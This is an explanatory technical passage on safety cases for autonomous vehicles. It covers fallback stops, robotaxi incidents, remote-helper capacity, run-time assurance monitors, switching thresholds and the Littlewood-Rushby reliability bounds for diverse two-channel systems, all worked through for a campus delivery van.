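| Stop in lane | 1.6 seconds and 5.9 metres on dry asphalt | Almost none | A place where a stationary van is not a hazard |
| Pull over 50 metres ahead | About 18 seconds at 10 km/h | The position of the kerb, and anything beside or under the van | A free space at the roadside |
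| Ask a remote helper | Seconds on a normal day, minutes when many vehicles ask | A working data link and a clear picture of the scene | Somewhere safe to wait |
| Hand over to a person | Tens of seconds if the person was not paying attention | An explanation that the person can grasp quickly | A person on board or nearby, and working controls |

Slowing down is usually the easiest response to justify. The van needs 2.2 metres to stop at 10 km/h, compared with 5.9 metres at 20 km/h, and has a quarter of the energy if it hits someone. Because slowing down rarely does harm, the company can have the van do it after even a small drop in the estimate.

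Slowing down may not be enough, though. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, recalled its driverless cars in May 2026 because of how they responded to floods. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane that could be impassable but only slow down instead of stopping.

A change of route needs the earliest warning, because the van must still have a junction ahead where it can turn off. The slow whole-task simulations described earlier suit this decision, especially before departure. Handing over to a person who is not already watching is too slow for an emergency, given the finding that drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering. A handover can work once the van has stopped.

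### Why pulling over needs more information than stopping

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company. An investigation by the engineering firm Exponent, summarised in Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), found that the robotaxi had correctly detected and tracked the pedestrian and the other car. But it pulled over because it classified its own collision with her as a side impact.

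The manoeuvre dragged her about 20 feet (six metres). Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports two more of Exponent's findings. The car did not register that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, because of an error in its estimated position. One of its cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs until the final stop, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never classified or tracked her. Exponent found no problem with the sensors or the maintenance, so a monitor that looked only for broken equipment would not have detected a fault.

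California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The state said one reason was that the company had not disclosed that the car moved forward after the impact. Cruise acknowledged this movement in its own statement. Koopman (2024), who analysed the investigation reports, notes that many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs and the company then cut 24 per cent of its workforce.

Pulling over relied on the software's judgement of the type of collision, the car's position and whether anyone was in the way, and it was wrong about all three. Staying put would not have depended on any of these judgements. A safety case can therefore make an immediate stop the default after any collision, and allow further movement only with positive evidence that nobody is under or beside the vehicle.

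In early 2026, several companies wrote to US Senator Edward Markey about their remote helpers. His office published the letters together in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, which begins with Interiano (2026). In another letter, Waymo explains that its cars pull over when they detect a collision, whether or not a remote helper confirms it. An assessor should ask what evidence a car needs before it moves.

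### Responding early enough

*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for coping with events such as sensor failures and hidden pedestrians. Reactive methods respond once the vehicle has detected the event, so they cannot help if every available action by then leads to a crash. Proactive methods prepare for several possible futures before the vehicle can tell which one will happen.

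Suppose a parked lorry hides the pavement, so the van can see a waiting pedestrian only when it is 4 metres from the crossing. With a reactive planner, the van arrives at 20 km/h, detects a pedestrian stepping out and brakes, but it needs 5.9 metres to stop. A proactive planner makes two plans, one for a clear crossing and one for a pedestrian. The plans must begin in the same way, because the van cannot yet tell which one it will need, and this shared beginning must leave room to stop. With v for the speed in metres per second:

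0.5v + v²/(2 × 5) ≤ 4

The highest speed that satisfies this is 4.3 m/s, or about 15 km/h. The van slows to that speed before it reaches the lorry and speeds up again if the crossing is clear.

Zheng and colleagues limit this approach to "known unknowns", events that the designers can describe in advance but whose timing they can't predict. If the van's estimate is low because a lorry hides the pavement, the planner can prepare for a pedestrian. If it is low because the camera image looks unfamiliar, the planner has no particular event to prepare for, and the van can only slow down or stop. According to the review, methods for physical hazards often come with formal guarantees, while methods for unfamiliar inputs rely heavily on testing.

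Neither approach helps if the vehicle doesn't detect a problem. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six times in April 2026 when its cars in Phoenix did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles.

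Waymo says the cause was that the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. A better self-assessment might have helped with the first problem but would not have fixed the second, because a car can have the right information and still rank the hazards wrongly.

In The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), Philip Koopman said that driverless cars often do not recognise that they are in trouble and so do not ask for help. A Waymo spokesperson replied that unusual incidents were becoming less frequent as the company expanded. Waymo's remedy for the construction zones addresses part of Koopman's objection. The new software slows the car when it detects that the car *may* be in a construction zone, so weak evidence is enough to trigger a mild response. Waymo also changed its operations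 to identify planned zones better, so safety depends less on what each car recognises.

### Run-time assurance

Engineers can build the switch to a simpler controller as a separate safety layer, an approach called run-time assurance. One of its best-known forms is the Simplex architecture, in which a high-performance controller does most of the driving and a verified baseline controller takes over when the vehicle comes close to breaking a safety condition. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, describes a similar arrangement. A complex function controls the aircraft until a safety monitor detects that it is nearing a limit, and a switch then passes control to a recovery function. The manufacturer can then concentrate its assurance work on the monitor, the switch and the recovery function.

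In the campus van, the complex function might be a neural network that steers and brakes. The recovery function might only brake in a straight line, and the monitor might compare the distance to the nearest obstacle with the stopping distance. Both are simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly. A learned competence estimate can start the recovery earlier than the monitor would but, as with the depot arm's laser scanner, it must not override the monitor.

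The arrangement is harder to apply on roads than it looks in the diagram. Zheng and colleagues point out that the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the safety layer's model, and give the example of an icy road that neither the main controller nor the safety layer takes into account. On wet cobbles, the van's monitor would still use a stopping distance of 5.9 metres, although the van needs 9. The recovery function also needs its own information, or it will miss the same pedestrians as the main controller. Zheng and colleagues describe a "Blind Safe Stop" that uses only wheel-speed and steering sensors, without any external positioning. The van could make such a stop even if every camera failed, but it could not avoid a cyclist while doing so.

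A safety layer can also hide how bad the main controller is by correcting its errors before anyone notices them. The company should therefore record every intervention, including those that nobody on the road would have noticed.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) shows that a safety layer of this kind may not detect a command that is safe for now but ruins the rest of the trip. Tsai and Hariri gave a simulated vehicle faulty commands, such as skipping a checkpoint, entering a restricted area or choosing a route too long for its remaining fuel, and compared several monitors over 108 runs each.

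| Monitor | Mission faults detected | Missions completed | Average fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 44% | 0 |
| Simplex, watching vehicle safety only | 0% | 44% | 1.4 |
| Mission rules applied to the current state | 41% | 44% | 30.3 |
| Mission rules applied to predicted states | 59% | 73% | 5.4 |

The third monitor detected many of the faults, but the vehicle completed no more missions with it than with no monitor, because it often stepped in when the mission was already in serious trouble. The fourth monitor, which predicted the result of each command before the vehicle carried it out, cut the rate of entering restricted areas from 31 to 15 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the fourth monitor, because Tsai and Hariri injected faults that broke exactly the rules it checked. A mission can also be completed unsafely. But checking the remaining charge could matter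 for safety, because a van with a flat battery cannot move from where it stopped.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose the van's estimate is a well-calibrated probability. Let q be the chance of a dangerous failure if the van carries on, and r the chance that stopping does harm. If the two kinds of harm are equally serious, and stopping would prevent the failure, the van should stop when:

q > r

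With the earlier figure of one harmful stop in 1,000, the van should stop when its estimated chance of success falls below 99.9 per cent. Just past a blind bend on a faster road, one stop in ten might do harm, which would lower the threshold to 90 per cent. If a failure were ten times as serious as a harmful stop, the two thresholds would rise to 99.99 and 99 per cent.

A single threshold for the whole campus would thus be too cautious in some places and too lax in others. The company could store a separate value of r for each stretch of road, based on its width, traffic and sight lines. It would also need an estimate accurate to within a tenth of a percentage point, and checking that accuracy takes thousands of runs. If the estimate is only a score, the company can set the threshold with the residual-risk formula instead.

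The safety layer also needs a physical margin. Zheng and colleagues describe a switching rule that keeps the main controller in charge only while a measure of safety is at or above a margin δ. For the van, the measure could be the distance to the crossing minus the stopping distance. If the monitor takes up to 0.3 seconds to raise an alarm, the van can travel another 1.7 metres before the alarm. Adding 0.5 metres for position error makes δ 2.2 metres, so the recovery function must take over at least 8.1 metres before the crossing. This margin does not cover wet cobbles, where the van needs 9 metres to stop even if the alarm is instant.

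### Preventing rapid switching

An estimate that hovers around the threshold can make a vehicle switch repeatedly between normal driving and fallback. Zheng and colleagues call this chattering. It can happen because many faults develop gradually or are ambiguous, such as when a sensor drifts out of calibration.

Suppose the van stops when its estimate falls below 95 per cent, and six estimates in a row are 96, 94, 96, 93, 97 and 94. With only that threshold, it would switch between driving and stopping five times. If it needed an estimate above 98 per cent to set off again, it would stop once and stay stopped. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds hysteresis. They can also require the estimate to stay high for a minimum time before the van resumes.

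The van could also wait for several low estimates in a row before stopping, but this delays every justified stop. With ten checks a second, waiting for three low estimates adds 0.2 seconds, in which the van travels 1.1 metres. With one check a second, as in the Jackal experiments, it adds 2 seconds and 11 metres. It is therefore safer to require consecutive readings before ending a stop than before starting one.

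A vehicle can also respond gradually. Zheng and colleagues describe a method that widens the safety margin continuously as the system becomes less certain, which avoids abrupt manoeuvres. The margin will be too small if the system underestimates its uncertainty.

The rule for ending a stop can cause a dangerous failure. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus, or were about to, drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The rule has to depend on the hazard, in this case on whether the lights are off and the arm is back in. A minimum waiting time would not reliably prevent the failure, since children may take longer to board than the designers expected.

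### When many vehicles stop at once

A stop that is reasonable for one vehicle can cause serious trouble when hundreds of vehicles stop at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars got in the way of the emergency services, in one case delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars had stopped in the middle of junctions, where other drivers had to swerve around them.

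Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains what went wrong. The company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote helper that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a surge in requests and the helpers fell behind, so some cars waited in streets already congested. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

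Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This reduces the load on the helpers but also removes their check, so the safety case needs evidence that the cars can cross safely without it. The 7,000 crossings are not enough evidence. Even if all of them went well, they would show with 95 per cent confidence only that dangerous failures occur less often than about once in 2,300 crossings, and that rate would include crossings that a helper had confirmed.

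Stopped vehicles can also block each other. Stanford CIS noted that some of the stranded robotaxis did, so clearing the streets might have required moving them in a particular order. That is difficult if the software and remote helpers treat each car as independent.

Dozens of Waymo cars stalled for a different reason on 4 July 2026, in heavy traffic after the fireworks in San Francisco. Waymo blamed severe congestion, large crowds and unplanned road closures, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). Some cars drove away when the traffic cleared, but others ran out of charge while idling. KQED reported that more than 30 were stuck in the event's only parking area. Tow trucks could not get through the traffic and the cars were not cleared for two hours, according to a letter from the city's emergency management department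 cited by The Star.

Waymo had prepared for the event by sending an employee to the city's emergency centre, restricting where passengers could hail a car, and having a team ready to take control of stuck vehicles. Waymo did not mention overloaded helpers in its explanation, and more helpers could not have made space in a traffic jam. A forecast of traffic and battery charge might have kept some of the cars away. In a safety case, the claim that a stopped vehicle is in a stable state should therefore include how long the vehicle's battery will last and how the vehicle will leave.

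Four days later, NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles about "a clear pattern" of interference with police, firefighters and paramedics. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and flashing lights. The agency called this a functional insufficiency, ISO 21448's term for a weakness in a system that is not broken. The letter does not specify how many vehicles were in the way because they had made a fallback stop. The reason makes little difference to an ambulance crew, since an empty, stationary car blocks the road either way. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Stillman in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that emergency crews do not bring extra people to drive vehicles away.

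The chance that a stop does harm therefore depends on more than the traffic behind the vehicle. For the campus van, it includes the chance that an ambulance needs the road before anyone can move the van. The company could ban stops at the entrance to the medical centre, give the emergency services a way to move the van, and limit how many vans may wait in one street.

### How many remote helpers are enough

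Remote helpers usually give advice while the vehicle keeps driving itself. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 helpers were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per helper, although not every vehicle is on the road at once. By August the fleet had grown to nearly 4,000.

Waymo's letter to Senator Markey puts the average time between a request and an answer at "a matter of seconds", and adds that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an answer arrives. But an average is little help in estimating the wait on a day when many cars send requests at once. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Markey's office, states that all seven companies it questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. The request rates and handling times in the following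 example are therefore invented.

Suppose each request takes a helper 30 seconds. Seventy helpers can then handle 140 requests a minute. On a normal day the fleet makes 100 requests a minute, or one per vehicle every half hour. The helpers are busy 71 per cent of the time, and if requests arrive at random, about one in 200 has to wait.

Suppose an outage doubles the rate to 200 requests a minute for ten minutes. The helpers fall behind by 60 requests a minute, so by the end 600 vehicles are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait more than four minutes. Once the rate returns to normal, the helpers need another 15 minutes to clear the queue. If 1,500 vehicles asked at the same moment, the last answer would come after 11 minutes. Answering them all within one minute would take 750 helpers.

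A real queue could be shorter, because many cars resolve their own requests, or longer, because Waymo certifies its helpers only for certain types of request. Small operators have less spare capacity. If one supervisor looks after ten campus vans, and each van requests help about every 20 minutes and needs a minute of attention, the supervisor will be busy when about two in five requests arrive. If fog makes all ten vans request help at once, the last will wait nine minutes for the supervisor's attention.

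The companies' letters describe several ways to cope with this. Zoox monitors how busy its helpers are and can add more or reduce the number of available robotaxis. According to Interiano, Aurora requires its driverless trucks to remain safe if a helper doesn't respond for any reason, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars look for a safe place to pull over if they can't keep a stable connection. With such a design, the safety case doesn't need the claim that a helper will answer in time. It still has to show that the vehicle is safe while it waits, even for the longest plausible wait and with other vehicles waiting nearby.

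Delays in the data link matter less for advice than for remote driving. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. At 20 km/h the campus van travels 1.4 metres in 250 milliseconds, which could matter if somebody were steering it remotely but not if it is waiting at a junction for an answer. Companies that allow remote control limit it to low speeds. Tesla's operators can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and cannot drive it faster than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but by February 2026 had used it only in training.

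A quick answer can also be wrong. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a helper. The companies told Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but this car could not detect that the answer it had requested was wrong. A vehicle that asks for help because it can't interpret a scene often can't check the reply reliably. A safety case that counts the helper and the vehicle's own check as two safeguards therefore needs evidence from cases where the helper was wrong.

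### Whether competence reports help people decide

Conlon and colleagues carried out two human studies in 2022, which they summarise in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*. In one, people who received the robot's self-assessment before the task made better choices about when to rely on the robot. In the other, a navigation task in which people could change the robot's level of autonomy, self-assessments improved performance and trust. The summary is evidence that self-assessments can help, but it gives no participant numbers or effect sizes, so it can't be used to estimate how many accidents they would prevent.

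In the 2022 studies, people received the reports before the task, when they had time to think. Conlon and colleagues have also tried updating the reports during the task, but they have done this with a supervisor only in the Jackal demonstration, where the first author acted as the supervisor.

The wording of a report can hide important differences in confidence. In that demonstration, the robot reported "very good confidence" for any score from 0.75 upwards, "good confidence" from 0.6 and "fair confidence" from 0.4. These labels may suit a robot whose main risk is arriving late. For the campus van, a sensible threshold could be 99.9 per cent, but a supervisor would see "very good confidence" for scores above that threshold and for any score below it down to 0.75. The company could instead display what the supervisor should do, such as "wait" or "check the crossing", and why the estimate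 is low.

The supervisor's reliability also limits what a warning can achieve. If the estimate flags 90 per cent of dangerous failures, and the supervisor responds correctly and in time to 80 per cent of those warnings, 72 per cent of dangerous failures are prevented. The company has to measure the supervisor's response rate under realistic conditions. Because fewer than one in 100 of the van's alarms is real, supervisors may get used to dismissing them. An experiment in which the robot fails in half its runs would not reveal this complacency, because participants would have good reason to stay alert.

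A more useful trial would last for whole shifts, with real failures as rare as the company's budget allows. It would include staged cases in which the estimate is wrongly high, to test whether supervisors notice the danger despite a reassuring display. As in the tests of the monitor itself, 29 real warnings handled without a mistake would support a claim that supervisors respond correctly to at least 90 per cent of such warnings, if the warnings go to many supervisors.

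## Arguing how much risk a self-assessment removes

If a low estimate makes the campus van stop, the company will want to claim how much safer this makes the van. That depends largely on whether the monitor fails in the same conditions as the software it checks. A simple check that engineers can prove correct may justify claiming a larger reduction in risk than a learned estimator with good test results, because its rare failures are easier to reason about. But a simple check can't detect many of the mistakes that a driverless vehicle makes.

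### The branch of the argument

Suppose the company claims that the self-assessment and the stop it triggers reduce dangerous failures at occupied crossings from 100 to no more than 10 per million demands. To support this claim, it must show that the monitor detects the dangerous failures, that the alarm comes in time, that the monitor doesn't fail for the same reasons as the planner and the pedestrian detector, and that the stop prevents the harm.

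A reviewer will look for defeaters at each step. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) classifies them by what they challenge. A rebutting defeater is a reason a claim may be false, such as a log of pedestrians that the monitor missed. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as wrongly labelled test images. An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the inference, such as using accurate test results from sunny days to support a claim about fog.

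| Claim | Evidence | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects the dangerous failures | Detection rates for natural failures, by cause | Most test failures were injected, and were easier to detect |
| The alarm comes in time | Distance left at each alarm, compared with the stopping distance on the worst surface in the ODD | A good average hides late alarms for some causes |
| The monitor and the software it watches rarely fail together | An analysis of shared sensors, data and models, and counts of joint failures in fog, glare and rain | Both use the same camera, training images or grip value |
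| The fallback prevents the harm | Results of justified stops in the conditions that cause them | The condition that triggered the alarm also makes stopping dangerous |

The company can multiply the success rates along this chain if it measures each one only on the failures that the previous step handled successfully. If the monitor flags 60 of 100 dangerous failures in time, and stopping prevents harm in 54 of those 60, the branch prevents harm in 54 per cent of dangerous failures.

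The company needs the claim about joint failures to justify using a detection rate from tests as the detection rate on the road. The claim does not add another number to this multiplication.

### Why failure rates cannot be multiplied

Without a monitor, the van fails dangerously on one demand in 10,000, so p = 10⁻⁴. In tests, the monitor catches 95 per cent of injected failures. The company multiplies p by the 5 per cent that the monitor misses and claims a remaining failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per demand, which excludes any harm from the stops.

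But the monitor uses the same camera as the detector. Suppose fog hides pedestrians from the detector and also keeps the monitor from noticing the failure, and that hardly any of the injected failures involved fog. If the monitor catches only 60 per cent of real failures, the remaining rate is 4 × 10⁻⁵, or 40 per million, which is eight times the rate the company claimed.

This can happen even if the tests were accurate. Perhaps 37 of the 100 failures per million demands occur in fog, where the monitor catches none, and it catches 60 of the other 63. Tests in clear weather would then correctly show that it catches about 95 per cent of failures, although it catches only 60 per cent overall. The formula p(1 − c) is correct, but c must be the share of real failures that the monitor detects.

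Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain why engineers should expect this problem. They consider systems with two channels, either of which can make the system safe. Some demands are harder than others, whoever designs the channel. If one channel fails, the demand was probably a hard one, so the other channel is more likely to fail too. Experiments with separately developed programs have borne this out. Two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands will therefore generally fail together more often than once in a million. For channels A and B, the probability that both fail is:

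P(both fail) = pfd_A × pfd_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here pfd is a channel's average probability of failure on demand, θ is its probability of failure on a particular kind of demand, and the covariance measures how far the two θs rise and fall together. Suppose one in 100 of the van's demands occurs in fog. The monitor would miss every failure in fog and just under 5 per cent elsewhere, so its average miss rate is 5.7 per cent. Multiplying the two channels' averages gives 5.7 failures per million demands. The covariance adds 34.3, for a total of 40. The company can calculate the covariance only if it already knows how the detector and the monitor perform in each condition.

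Bloomfield and colleagues give two examples of how much assuming independence can lower the estimated error rate. Five independent sensors that each detect 90 per cent of objects would detect 99.1 per cent by majority vote. Two cameras that each miss 15 per cent of vehicles would both miss about 2 per cent if they failed independently, but 15 per cent if they always missed the same vehicles. They think a company is more likely to find limits on the dependence than to prove independence. They also expect some shared problems to be easier to detect than others. Rain may degrade several sensors in different ways, so comparing their outputs can reveal the errors, but an object missing from everyone's training data may cause all the sensors to make the same error.

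The University of York's *Mitigating potential deviations*, guidance for road vehicles, recommends diversity but warns against assuming that failures are independent. It advises developers to use experimental data, where possible, to judge how correlated the failures are. For the van, that means testing the detector and the monitor on the same foggy approaches and counting how often both fail.

### A channel that may be perfect

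Multiplication is justified in one case. Littlewood and Rushby's work on this case grew out of the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the UK in the early 1990s. Either of the station's two protection systems could shut down the reactor. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler. Nobody could plausibly claim that the primary system was free of faults, but the secondary system might have been.

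Littlewood and Rushby call a channel "perfect" if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it operates. Assessors can't be certain that a channel is perfect, so they estimate the probability that it isn't. The theorem is:

P(system fails on a random demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

In this formula, p_A is the probability that channel A fails on the demand, and p_B is the probability that channel B is imperfect. The proof is short:

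1. If B is perfect, it makes the system safe on every demand. The system can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does.
3. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design, the same on every demand, so it gives no information about whether A will fail on this one.
4. The two events are therefore independent, and their probabilities can be multiplied.

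The covariance term disappears because fog can make an imperfect channel more likely to fail but can't make a perfect design imperfect.

The theorem assumes that either channel can make the system safe by itself, that the two channels share little or no machinery, and that the safety properties used to define failure are the right ones. It also assumes that p_A and p_B are known. In practice, assessors have only beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be linked. An assessor who sees A fail a test may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and then trust B less as well.

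Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by putting all such common causes into a separate probability, C, and assuming that the system is certain to fail if one of them exists:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

P_A and P_B are now the assessors' own estimates, which exclude the common causes. With C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands. Half of that comes from C. If the developers improved both channels until P_A and P_B were each 10⁻⁴, the product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the bound would stay just above 10⁻⁵. UK assessors often set a "claim limit" of around 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system, which Littlewood and Rushby interpret as an allowance for doubts that can't be fully removed.

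They also describe a result by Littlewood and Povyakalo, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", that doesn't require independent beliefs. If assessors are 95 per cent confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, they can be 85 per cent confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. The remaining 15 per cent doubt leaves room for a much higher failure probability, so they should not treat 10⁻⁸ as the expected value.

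### Why a learned estimator does not qualify

The van's monitor doesn't drive the van. It only raises an alarm when the main system seems to be failing. Littlewood and Rushby adapt the theorem to this arrangement, which guidelines for aircraft systems recommend:

undetected failure rate ≤ M + F_A × P_B

M is the rate of failures from anything the main system and the monitor share, such as a sensor. F_A is the main system's failure rate from all other causes, and P_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect.

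Suppose the van brakes whenever a laser scanner measures an obstacle closer than the stopping distance. Engineers can specify this check completely, prove that the code matches the specification, and test it. Littlewood and Rushby consider a probability of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a channel with strong evidence of this kind. Suppose also that 10 of the van's 100 failures per million demands have causes that also defeat the check, such as wet cobbles or fog thick enough to scatter the laser. With the most cautious probability, 10⁻², the bound is 10 + 90 × 0.01, or about 11 failures per million.

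If a learned estimator known to miss 5 per cent of failures replaces the check, P_B is 1 because the estimator is certainly imperfect. The bound is then 100 per million, the same as with no check.

A monitor with a 1 per cent miss rate will miss failures sooner or later, and those misses may all occur in fog, whereas a monitor with a 1 per cent probability of imperfection will most likely never miss one. Littlewood and Rushby say that if testing reveals a single failure in the supposedly perfect channel, the claim that it may be perfect is lost and the developers must replace the whole channel. A learned estimator that has not yet missed anything can hardly support that claim either, because a proof would need a complete specification of a pedestrian's appearance, which nobody can write. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2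 system*, likewise restrict the simple product to special cases where the second channel is simple enough to be possibly perfect.

The estimator may still prevent many accidents, and the company can claim credit for a detection rate measured on enough natural failures. The company could also treat the estimator as part of channel A and keep the laser check as the monitor. It would then test the planner and estimator together, on demands that occur as often as they do in service, and count the dangerous failures. Any benefit would appear as a lower failure rate for the pair, so the company would not need to claim that the two fail independently. But testing may not be able to show that benefit, because Littlewood and Rushby think it can give strong evidence only down to a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴, which the van already achieves without the estimator.

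### A perfect monitor of the wrong thing

A monitor can cause harm even when it meets its specification. On 12 May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, went into a series of stalls. One of its monitors treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and so as a sign that a data bus had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the monitor's alarm led to an automatic reset. The pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

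Littlewood and Rushby use "fidelity" for how well the monitored property matches the event that matters. Fidelity varies from one demand to the next, so assessors have to measure it as a reliability rather than include it in the probability of perfection. The van's laser check also has imperfect fidelity, since its code may be flawless but use a stopping distance that is too short for wet cobbles. The company has to estimate separately how often the road, the scanner or the assumed stopping distance makes the check misleading.

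False alarms need a separate argument. Where they would have serious consequences, Littlewood and Rushby suggest a probability as low as 10⁻⁶ that the monitor has a flaw that could cause them. Developers can relax this to about 10⁻³ if failure-free tests show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise a false alarm.

Efforts to prevent false alarms can also create a common cause of failure. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that moved fuel between tanks could not send its commands. A separate unit monitored fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored that unit's alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms, since the main computers had better data. On the van, letting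 a high competence estimate cancel the laser check's alarm would repeat this mistake.

As a remedy, they suggest monitoring a property taken directly from the safety case. For the A340, this could have been the distribution of fuel between the tanks, which would have triggered an alarm much earlier than low fuel at the engines.

### Simple guards and failures of perception

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, turn this preference for simple monitors into a general approach. They argue that engineers need to understand the behaviour of a critical component almost completely, and that this isn't feasible for machine learning. The system should therefore depend on its AI as little as possible, and several layers of less complex systems, some of them conventional and highly assured, should guard the AI. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it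 simplistic to justify the layers by multiplying their failure rates, because nobody can validate the assumption that the layers fail independently.

One advantage of their approach is that a guard often doesn't need to interpret the scene. The laser check will stop the van for a child or a litter bin without distinguishing between them, and it may detect a pedestrian in a grey coat whom the camera missed.

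Bloomfield and Rushby also give the counter-argument that simple guards miss many failures of perception and respond crudely to others. If the van misreads a red light, or doesn't notice the extended stop arm on a school bus, a scanner may detect nothing in the van's path until a child steps out. The same scanner may make the van brake hard for a drifting plastic bag. A guard that recognises traffic lights and stop arms needs perception of its own, which in practice means more machine learning.

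Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, accept that a guard for perception may have to use AI. They want such checkers to be diverse and "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". Most learned estimators would have difficulty meeting this condition. In a million demands, the van fails dangerously 100 times, while a monitor with a 1 per cent false alarm rate is wrong about 10,000 times, although most of those errors do no harm.

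Bloomfield and colleagues describe an alternative in which software keeps a model of the van's surroundings and predicts what each sensor should report next. If one sensor's output differs from the prediction, that sensor is probably wrong. If many differ, the surroundings have probably changed, and the software updates the model. This could reveal that a pedestrian has disappeared from one camera's output while the other sensors still track her. It wouldn't help with a pedestrian whom no sensor had detected.

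The disagreement matters less once the company sorts its dangerous failures by how they can be detected. The company can claim credit under the theorem for a simple guard against failures that a measurement of distance, speed or visibility can reveal, but must reduce that credit to account for the guard's limited fidelity. When only recognition can reveal a failure, the best evidence available is a measured detection rate, and the top claim should allow for the uncertainty in that rate.

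### How Assurance 2.0 handles doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby also developed a method for writing safety cases that makes doubts like the one about fog harder to overlook. Its manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), calls for deductive reasoning wherever possible, so that a claim must be true if everything supporting it is true. The argument "The monitor caught 95 per cent of injected failures, so it will catch 95 per cent of real ones" is not deductive unless the author adds a claim that the injected failures are as hard to detect as real ones. A reviewer can then challenge that claim.

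Authors build the argument from five kinds of step: splitting a claim into parts, replacing it with an equivalent claim, making it more precise, calculating or proving a value, and incorporating evidence. They then search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, partly by writing counter-cases. A counter-case for the van would argue that the monitor removes far less risk than the company says, and would probably begin with fog. This search is meant to reduce confirmation bias, since people who have spent months on an argument tend to look for evidence that supports it.

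*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes three perspectives in the method. The positive perspective covers the argument for the claim, the negative one covers the defeaters, and the residual one covers unresolved defeaters, which somebody must accept before the case is complete. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to the misuse of advanced AI models in cyberattacks. Here too, authors either refute a defeater or accept it as a residual doubt.

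The company could answer the fog defeater by giving the monitor a different kind of sensor and repeating the tests, or by lowering its claim to a detection rate of 60 per cent. It could also exclude fog from the ODD. If the van never met an occupied crossing in fog, the 37 fog failures would disappear, and undetected failures would fall from 40 to about 3 per million demands. If one in ten of the foggy demands still occurred, the figure would be about 7. The van would need a reliable way to recognise fog, but a visibility meter at the depot is a much better candidate for possible perfection than a learned estimator.

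The company might instead accept the doubt, perhaps because fog is very rare on this campus. The safety case should then record who accepted it, on what evidence, and what would make the company reconsider, such as more than five foggy mornings in a year.

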